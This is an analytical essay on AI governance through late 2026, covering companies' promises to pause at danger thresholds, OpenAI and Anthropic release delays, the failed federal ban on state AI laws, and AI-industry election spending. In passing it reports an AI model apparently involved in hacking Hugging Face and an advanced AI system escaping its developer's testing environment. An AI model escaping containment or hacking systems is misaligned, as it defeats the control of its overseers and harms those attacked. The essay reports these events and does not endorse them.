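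In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected to the strategy behind the delays. Amodei wants Anthropic to lead the industry so that competitors will copy its safety practices, but he concedes that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz doubted that spreading those practices was worth the acceleration when even Anthropic's were, in his view, far from adequate.

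OpenAI's release dates are ambiguous evidence. The company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model fell short in alignment tests, according to "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (Reuters, September 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* attributes slower releases to stricter requirements. But GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's "AI #195" (November 2026), so customers waited only a month or two longer than planned. A cancelled release also doesn't show that research slowed down, since a company can keep using and improving a model it doesn't sell. The halt to frontier training in August is better evidence because it affected development directly.

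Whether this amounts to a slowdown depends on the comparison. Anthropic and OpenAI each deliberately gave up some weeks of progress, so both probably moved more slowly than they could have. They may still have moved faster than in 2025. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. At twice the old speed, a company that stopped completely for six weeks would still get about 77% more done in a year than it used to. Two companies had slowed down briefly, but the industry as a whole had not been shown to have done so, and nobody had paused in the sense of the 2023 letter.

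On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They offered their proposals as a starting point for shared standards. Anthropic will postpone its training run beyond January if it is dissatisfied with its progress on safety, and it alone will make that judgement.

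## Company promises to stop at danger thresholds

Anthropic used to have a written promise to stop training or releasing stronger models whenever its safeguards fell behind what the models could do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had looser versions, and in May 2024 sixteen companies made a similar promise at a government summit in Seoul. Anthropic removed its general promise in February 2026. By that December, OpenAI still had one, with an exception that depended on rivals' conduct, and Google DeepMind had never made a firm one. Anthropic will have no written rule to apply when it decides in January whether to delay its next frontier model further.

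### How the promise works

A developer describes a dangerous ability in advance and tests its models for it. If a model has the ability, the developer promises not to go further until its safeguards reduce the risk. Unlike the pause proposed in 2023, this promise doesn't require anyone to stop on a particular date, and the developer knows what would allow it to resume.

Anthropic published the first such policy, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The company committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing new ones, whenever its safeguards fell short of the level their abilities required.

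The developer whose model can help a student make a dangerous virus would have had to meet ASL-3, which includes filters that are hard to bypass and better protection against theft. If its filters kept failing, it would have had to hold the model back. If its security was too weak, it would also have had to stop training stronger models.

Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had hoped that its staff would treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, that competitors would copy the policy, and that evidence that a model had crossed a threshold would help persuade governments to act. The first two hopes were largely fulfilled. Anthropic built better filters to meet ASL-3, which it activated in May 2025, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the original.

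The obvious weakness is that the company chooses the threshold, runs the tests, judges the results and can rewrite the policy.

### What Seoul asked for and what Paris got

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* lists the sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to publish a framework setting thresholds for intolerable risk. If it could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*). The thresholds were due before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Each company would decide for itself what was intolerable, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*.

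National leaders gave the promise very mild support. In their declaration, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, they only "note" the companies' commitments. Their ministers went further the next day. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), 27 countries and the EU took on some of the work. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, they agreed for the first time to develop shared thresholds, including a view on when a model's abilities would pose severe risks without safeguards. They were to work on proposals in the months before the Paris summit.

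The companies did better than the governments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, including ten of the original sixteen signatories. Those ten include most of the signatories with models near the frontier. All ten published a version by the end of the Paris summit, which was the deadline, though six did so only that month and xAI's was a draft. The six signatories missing from METR's list are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

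Governments produced no shared thresholds at the Paris summit, and the United States and Britain declined to sign even a declaration without them. The ministers' part of the plan lapsed without any announcement.

### Anthropic removes the promise

Anthropic's promise had exceptions before 2026. In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards on these grounds, it would have had to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

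The company also changed its requirements as it got closer to having to meet them. In 2023 it had promised to write its ASL-4 measures before it reached ASL-3. In March 2025 it dropped a related commitment to define the tests for each level one level ahead. On 14 May, eight days before it released its first model under the ASL-3 standard, it excluded more kinds of insider from the people whom ASL-3 security had to stop from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the dangers in question did not depend much on theft by a few employees. That may be right, but changing the standard so soon before having to meet it was likely to raise suspicion.

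The main change came in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are demanding. For instance, a developer whose AI can automate research should be able to make a strong argument that even malicious employees could not use it to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

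The current text, version 3.4, is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It still contains a promise to delay, in an appendix on competitors, but only in these situations:

- Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
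- Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

If Anthropic's closest competitor is three months behind and has weak safeguards, neither commitment applies, although this is when pressure to cut corners would be greatest. That scenario closely resembles 2026, when, by Amodei's account, American developers were rarely more than a few months apart.

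The definition of "highly capable" narrows the promise further. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if automated research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. If developers normally achieve a ninefold gain in a year from more compute and better methods together, they would have to achieve an 81-fold gain. A model does not qualify by being able to help a student make a virus. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against that danger, but it no longer promises to stop if they prove inadequate.

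### Why Anthropic changed it, and what critics answered

Anthropic gave three reasons. The first was that its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. The second reason was an "anti-regulatory political climate". The third was that some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that protecting a model against the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

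In the policy itself, Anthropic put more weight on competition. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

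Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not. In the LessWrong forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund also describe the old policy as a commitment to pause.

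Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, so it was entitled to change it, but the critics are right that the change made the policy less valuable. Anthropic could have made the same argument about careless competitors in 2023, when it made the promise anyway, and it admits in the 2026 text that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise before keeping it had required much sacrifice. The argument about impossible safeguards is better, since a company that knows it can't meet a standard should say so before it has to.

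The new policy adds some checks. Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it goes ahead with a dangerous model largely because competitors' models pose similar risks, the report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it chose, though any company can do that without a policy.

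### OpenAI's exception for rivals

OpenAI's first framework (2023) rated each model's risk after safeguards as low, medium, high or critical. The company promised to release a model only if that risk was medium or lower, and to continue developing one only if it was high or lower.

OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. Both the old and new versions allowed OpenAI to release a model with dangerous abilities if it thought its safeguards controlled them. Fortune (2025) therefore overstated the change when it reported that the company would now consider releasing high-risk models after previously ruling out anything above medium, because the old risk scores already took safeguards into account. The 2025 version bars the release of a model with "High" capabilities until OpenAI has sufficiently minimised the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during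 development, and halts development until OpenAI has worked out what they should be.

The more important change was an exception that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the danger to the world whatever OpenAI did. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it promised to confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer.

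These conditions make the exception narrower than it sounds, but OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met them. If a competitor released a virus-making model with no filters, almost any filter would be more protective. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments in another way, by no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models.

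OpenAI's promise faced a test on 7 August 2026, when the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. By 18 August, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (a late phase of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while some work on Astra continued under stricter security. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold, the first to do so, and described the safeguards it would require.

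This was less than the complete halt the framework called for at the Critical level. OpenAI could reply that in August it had not yet confirmed that Astra had reached that level. The framework probably influenced the company, since OpenAI officials measured Astra against it and imposed burdensome restrictions. But the hack of Hugging Face would have been a reason to stop even without the framework.

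### Google DeepMind's softer wording

Google DeepMind did not quite promise to stop at danger thresholds in its first framework, published four days before the Seoul summit. If a model approached a dangerous capability before the safeguards were ready, the company would either put development or release on hold or take other steps, such as running more precise tests (Google DeepMind, 2024).

Six days before the Paris summit, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote in the second version of its framework that its response "may" involve a hold. It also wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, reasoning that some safeguards do society little good unless everyone uses them. This is a reasonable point about theft, because a thief who can't steal one company's model may steal another's, but it is less convincing about an ability that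 only Google's model has.

In September 2025 Google DeepMind added explicit decisions about whether a risk was acceptable to its Frontier Safety Framework. In April 2026 it added lower "tracked" capability levels as earlier warnings, and announced them in a note on a blog post from seven months before (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review in the Frontier Risk newsletter, called the latest version an improvement but objected that it still relied on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

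| Company | Original promise | When it allowed for rivals' conduct | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training or delay release if safeguards fall behind (2023) | October 2024 | General promise removed; delays promised in two situations that depend on rivals |
| OpenAI | No release above medium remaining risk, no further development above high (2023) | April 2025 | Kept, with an exception for rivals' conduct; revision under way |
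| Google DeepMind | Hold development or release, or take other steps (2024) | February 2025 | No firm promise; the company judges whether the risk is acceptable |

### Did the new official language cause this?

Officials talked less about safety over the same period. Britain's "Safety Summit" of 2023 was followed by an "Action Summit" in Paris and an "Impact Summit" in New Delhi in February 2026. Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

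The names are poor evidence of what governments were prepared to do. Leaders in Seoul had already called the Paris meeting the "AI Action Summit" in the same declaration in which they noted the companies' promises (Australian Government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). The British institute was to concentrate on threats such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, which most company thresholds also cover. Voters also replaced the British government in July 2024 and the American one that November, so elections explain part of what looks like a change of mind.

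The dates also suggest that official language was not the main cause. Anthropic wrote its exception for reckless competitors in October 2024, before the American election, and Google DeepMind made its protocols conditional shortly before the Paris summit. Anthropic kept its general promise for a year after the summit, through both renamings. OpenAI's revision came two months after the summit, which fits better, but OpenAI justified it by referring to competitors.

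Still, the political climate probably mattered to Anthropic, which had expected governments to step in where one company could not act alone. It complained that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth while safety had made little progress in Washington. This was accurate in February 2026, although a company has an interest in blaming governments for its own retreat. All three companies had a reason to weaken their promises because of competition, and one less reason to keep them because of the lack of regulation.

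If official language were the main cause, the promises might have recovered when Washington became more worried about AI that summer. They had not recovered by December, though a few months is a short time for such a test. Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026), updated on 2 December, still listed the July version as current. OpenAI had not published the rewrite of its framework that Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August.

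The companies have instead asked for conditions that would bind everyone. In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its November proposal, described in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), would require all developers to show that their safeguards work before passing agreed capability limits, but it leaves those limits undecided. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

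Stopping may also cost companies less than they feared. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of its six-week delay. One day's trading is weak evidence, and six weeks is much easier to bear than an open-ended halt.

### What the law now requires of a framework

California, New York and Illinois have written the Seoul promise to publish into law, but none of them requires a developer to stop when it crosses a threshold. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe their thresholds for catastrophic risk, the safeguards they will apply, and how they will review those safeguards before releasing a model.

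California can punish a developer for breaking its published framework, but Anthropic and OpenAI keep their legal compliance documents separate from their voluntary policies. Anthropic has its Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May. Promises that appear only in the voluntary policies are therefore probably harder to enforce. Anthropic did not cite legal exposure as a reason for version 3.0, but it removed the promise less than two months after the law took effect.

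The closest surviving equivalent is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Its signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agree to continue developing or releasing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They write their own criteria for what is acceptable, much as they did after Seoul, but must give them to the European Commission, which has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models since August 2026. The company with the virus-making model could still release it in Europe if it explained to the regulator why it judged the risk acceptable.

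## The proposed federal ban on state AI laws

Proposals that much of the AI industry wants can also fail, so looking only at safety rules, such as the EU's liability directive or California's ban on unsafe releases, would exaggerate the industry's influence. In 2025 many of the largest technology companies and investors supported a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The House of Representatives passed it in May, but the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. President Trump and members of Congress have since tried narrower or weaker ways to override state laws, but by December 2026 none had become a statute.

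### A ban with no federal rules behind it

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides state law when the two conflict. Congress can use this power, known as preemption, to set a minimum standard that states may exceed, as it does with the minimum wage, or a limit that they may not exceed. The 2025 proposal would have stopped states from regulating AI but would not have created any federal rules to replace theirs.

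Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee put the ban into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large budget bill. For ten years, the ban would have stopped states and local governments from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It would have exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy, and general laws that treated AI like any other technology doing the same job.

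If the 55-year-old accountant whom a hiring system rejected had lived in Colorado, she could still have sued under ordinary discrimination law. But the proposed ban would have stopped the state from requiring the developer and the employer to take reasonable care against discrimination, as its new AI law was about to do.

Supporters of the ban argued that 50 different sets of rules would be expensive to follow, especially for start-ups, and would help China catch up. The expense is a real problem for a small company selling hiring software in every state, but less so for frontier developers, who can afford to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. Supporters also wanted to give Congress time to write a national law. Opponents replied that companies would have little reason to accept a national law once the states could no longer act. Opponents had the better argument, because Congress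 had already spent two years on hearings without passing a general AI law.

The House passed the budget bill 215 to 214, but the vote is poor evidence of support for the ban because the bill was mainly about taxes and spending. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she had not known about the AI clause and would have voted no if she had, which would have defeated the bill.

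### How the opposition came together

A budget bill of this kind needs only a simple majority in the Senate, rather than the 60 votes most bills need to overcome a filibuster, but every provision must have more than an incidental effect on federal spending or revenue. A plain ban on state laws would probably have failed that test, so Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, turned it into a condition on federal money. Under his first version, states that broke the ban could lose access to a $42 billion broadband programme. A later version applied to states that accepted a share of $500 million in new funding. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the wording still put the older broadband money at risk.

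By then the opposition was broad. Forty attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress in May, within days of the text's release, to defend laws they were responsible for enforcing. More than 260 state legislators followed in early June. On 27 June, 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to remove the clause. Child-safety groups wanted to keep state laws on chatbots and sexual deepfakes. Senator Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon also opposed the ban. Some in the industry objected too, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who called a ten-year moratorium too blunt.

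These people agreed on little else, but they all opposed the ban because it was so broad. A single clause threatened state laws on subjects as different as hiring, elections and music, and almost everyone wanted to keep at least one of those laws. Cruz was not proposing any federal protections, so he could offer his opponents only exemptions.

He tried this with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On 29 June they agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses, as long as those laws did not unduly burden AI. Campaigners feared that companies would use this condition to attack the exempted laws. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day and proposed deleting the whole clause, which only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep.

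Fewer senators opposed the ban than the 99 to 1 vote suggests. Cruz voted to delete it once the deal had collapsed, and other supporters had no reason to publicly defend a ban that was going to fail. Republicans held 53 seats and the vice president could break a tie, so four Republicans joining the Democrats were enough to defeat it. The Financial Times had reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging senators to pass the ban. They lost because governors and attorneys general, many of them Republicans, gave Republican senators a reason to oppose it.

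### What the president could do alone

Republicans were trying again by November (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). They hoped to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, but congressional leaders left it out. On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025).

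A president cannot repeal a state law. Trump could only direct federal officials to use powers that they already had.

| Instruction in the order | Main limit |
|---|---|
| The Justice Department sets up a task force to sue states over AI laws | Only a court can strike down a law |
| The Commerce Department lists "onerous" state laws and denies those states the remaining broadband money not needed for building networks | Only as far as federal law allows |
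| The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains when its ban on deception overrides state laws that make AI alter truthful answers | Courts do not have to accept its view |
| The Federal Communications Commission considers a national reporting standard for AI models | Its legal authority over AI is doubtful |
| White House advisers draft a law overriding conflicting state laws | Congress has to pass it |

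The advisers were not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, data centres or a state's own use of AI. But these exemptions applied only to the draft law, so the task force could still sue over a child-safety law.

One of the order's arguments for such lawsuits was that some states regulate beyond their borders and so interfere with interstate commerce. The Supreme Court had made that argument harder to make in 2023, when it upheld a California law on how farmers in other states raise pigs for pork sold in California. A state that regulates AI models sold to its own residents can defend its law in much the same way.

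Agencies were slow to act on the rest. The FTC's statement was due in March 2026, but on 1 July the commissioners voted only to seek comments on a draft, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Under the draft, federal law would override a law like Colorado's wherever the state law conflicted with "a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the FTC had no authority to preempt state law.

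The order came closest to succeeding in Colorado, whose law it had singled out by name. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over the law, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the replacement dropped many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have made legislators act faster, but legislators had already postponed the original law in August 2025, four months before Trump signed the order.

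### Offering something in exchange

In 2026 some supporters of preemption began to pair it with federal rules. The White House's framework, published on 20 March, still asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have overridden state laws on developing AI models but not laws on using them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

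Representative Lori Trahan (2026) presented the draft as a way to "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft would also have raised the annual budget of CAISI, the federal office that tests AI models, from $15 million to $100 million. The Colorado accountant would have been better off than under the 2025 ban, because the state could still have regulated the employer's use of the hiring system.

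The consumer group Public Citizen called the draft a "disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating" in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*. LawAI, a legal research group, considered it the best federal framework for frontier AI so far but opposed passing it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

The sponsors spent seven weeks collecting comments and narrowed the preemption, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. Joined by two more Republicans and two more Democrats, they introduced the revised bill on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents. In return, states could not impose new duties on developers in those areas. States could still enforce general laws, protect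 children and regulate businesses that use AI.

An unexpected show of AI capability helped the sponsors make their case. In Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the Indiana Republican Erin Houchin pointed out that an advanced AI system had escaped its developer's testing environment that week. In 2025, Republican supporters of preemption had mostly talked about removing rules, but Houchin used a safety incident to argue for a bill that combined preemption with new rules.

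### The money

Less than two months after the Senate vote, investors and AI executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), the network started with about $100 million and supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million.

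Meta set up its own committees in 2025 to influence state elections, starting with $20 million for California. On the other side, two former members of Congress founded Public First that autumn to support stronger safeguards, and hoped to raise $50 million. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a related non-profit, on condition that none of the money be spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

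Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress in Manhattan. It spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June 2026 Democratic primary. Public First spent nearly twice as much for him, about $15 million, but he lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry removed a candidate without getting an obviously friendlier one. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on Bores slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42% of everything they spent on primaries.

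Both networks then spent much less. On 26 October, Leading the Future still had $34 million in cash and had spent only $7.4 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge suggests that the committees had realised how unpopular AI had become, particularly because of data centres. The South Carolina race supports this reading, since the Democrat Annie Andrews made an issue of the money behind her opponent by calling her "Data Center Darline".

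| Race in 2026 | Spending by AI committees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-centre committee: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint lost |
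| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D). Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

AI committees spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats. It was a good year for Democrats, and most of the Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost, though Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that candidates supported by crypto or AI committees had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races decided. About two-thirds of the combined crypto and AI money came from the crypto industry, so the count is weaker evidence about AI than the headline suggests.

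Election results also cannot show whether the spending deterred legislators. A legislator who saw $8 million go into a single primary may decide not to sponsor a bill like the RAISE Act. If that has happened, it has not produced a federal ban. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### After the midterms

Democrats won control of Congress in November (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). On 19 November Trahan published a new outline of her bill that would make the federal rules a minimum standard. States could keep laws that protected people more, but federal law would override weaker ones.

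If the federal law gave developers seven days to report a serious incident, it would override California's 15-day deadline, but New York could keep its 72-hour one. Other comparisons would be harder. If Congress required a tougher audit than Illinois's, but every two years instead of every year, a court might have to decide which law was more protective.

A floor would also deny the industry most of what it wanted from preemption. Developers would still face different rules in different states, and the differences could grow as states added requirements. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes preemption as a fight that technology companies have already lost in the Senate. The companies could still get some of what they want, because Trump can veto a floor he thinks is too strict, and Democrats will not have the two-thirds majorities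 needed to override him. But Republicans cannot pass a broad ban without Democratic votes.

If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act by 3 January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, and New York's and Illinois's frontier AI laws will already be in force.

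## Which explanations fit the cases

No single explanation fits all eight cases. The simplest, that companies get whatever they ask for, fails because the industry lost on the federal ban. In the table, strong evidence means the cause came first and a document, a vote or an official's own decision connects it to the outcome. Partial evidence means the timing fits but there is no such connection, or the outcome would probably have been the same anyway. If a row omits an explanation, there is little evidence for it.

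| Proposal | Highest official endorsement | How it ended or changed | Strong evidence | Partial evidence | Back by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal personhood for robots | Non-binding resolution (2017) | The Commission never took it up; Parliament rejected it in 2020 | Weak legal form | Expert backlash, election | No; at least four US states forbid it |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Commission proposal (2022) | The Commission withdrew it in 2025 | Framing shift | Lobbying, redundancy, weak legal form | No |
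| Training-compute thresholds | Law in force (EU); executive order and export rule (US) | Washington dropped both of its thresholds; the EU and New York kept theirs | Election and weak legal form (US) | Lobbying (export rule), capability surprise (EU) | Not at federal level; they never left EU law |
| State bans on unsafe releases | Signed law (New York, 2025) | A veto in California; an amendment in New York | Governors' own preference for lighter laws | Lobbying, expert backlash | The ban, no; audits, in Illinois |
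| Federal licensing | None for licensing; an order for voluntary review (2026) | Licensing faded by 2024 | Capability surprise (for the revival) | Election, framing shift, lobbying | As voluntary review |
| Six-month pause | None | Officials never began work on it | None | Expert backlash | As calls for a slowdown |
| Company promises to stop | Ministerial statement (2024) | Governments set no shared thresholds; Anthropic removed its general promise | Weak legal form, competition between developers | Framing shift | The duty to publish a framework, yes; the promise, no |
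| Federal ban on state AI laws | One chamber's vote (2025) | The Senate deleted it | State officials' defence of their own laws | None | As an executive order and narrower bills |

Three causes in the table were not among the seven explanations that the cases were meant to test: the governors' preferences, competition between developers, and resistance from state officials. Competition is the most serious omission, because all three companies gave it as a reason for loosening their promises. The governors' preferences are a less satisfying explanation, because Newsom and Hochul may have got their views from lobbyists or advisers.

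### When experts agree and when they don't

Experts were closest to unanimous on robot personhood, but even there the open letter came too late to change the Commission's course. Advice that public bodies had requested had more influence than public protest.

Newsom could have cited eminent scientists for either decision on SB 1047, since Fei-Fei Li opposed the bill and Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported it. The pause letter divided even people who thought AI was dangerous. When a profession splits like this, opposition from some of its members can help a politician justify a decision but can't easily force one.

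The nearest thing to a general comparison of failed AI proposals points the same way. *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) studied 386 bills from all 50 states, looking for combinations of conditions shared by states with the same outcome. Highly educated states had more failed bills and higher failure rates. The researchers think this is because these states attempt more ambitious and technical bills, which attract scrutiny from industry, academia and civil society and divide the people who care about them. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the characteristics of states rather than the history of particular bills, and many of the bills were still pending when they stopped counting in October 2025.

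Expert backlash can be hard to tell apart from lobbying. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined a 2024 article in which 17 researchers called for AI policy based on scientific evidence. The article did not disclose that five of them had ties to companies. One was a vice president at Meta, and others, including Li of World Labs, had co-founded AI businesses. Having a company tie doesn't prove that it shaped someone's opinion, and people with such ties didn't all take the same side. Elon Musk supported SB 1047 while running an AI company. But a legislator counting the experts on each side would want to know about such ties.

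### What lobbyists asked for and what they got

Companies certainly have more contact with officials than anyone else. In 2023, 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI were with corporate interests, according to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). An earlier Corporate Europe Observatory count, from the period when lawmakers were negotiating the AI Act, put the figure at 86%, and at 66% for meetings with members of the European Parliament. In Washington that year, industry hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI, according to a count cited by Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*

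These numbers measure access. To learn what companies do with it, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 with experts in government, research and civil society. They asked about regulatory capture, which they defined as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence.

| Way of influencing policy | Interviews that mentioned it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (steering which problems and solutions officials discuss) | 15 |
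| Advocacy (lobbying, private meetings, events) | 13 |
| Academic capture (influencing researchers who then influence officials) | 10 |
| Information management (choosing what officials get to know) | 9 |

Most of the experts did not think American AI policy had been captured by then, though many worried about how much influence companies had. They mainly feared weak rules or none. Only three interviews touched on companies using regulation against competitors, which was the usual suspicion about OpenAI's support for licensing. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models, so the counts show which tactics informed outsiders notice but can't show which ones work.

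Public comments on proposed regulations are much easier to study, because agencies publish them. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal rules and requests for information related to AI, and used language models to extract the evidence each one cited. Business comments contained less evidence than other comments of the same length, though they should have contained the most if companies controlled regulators by burying them in technical material. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues therefore found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through comments alone.

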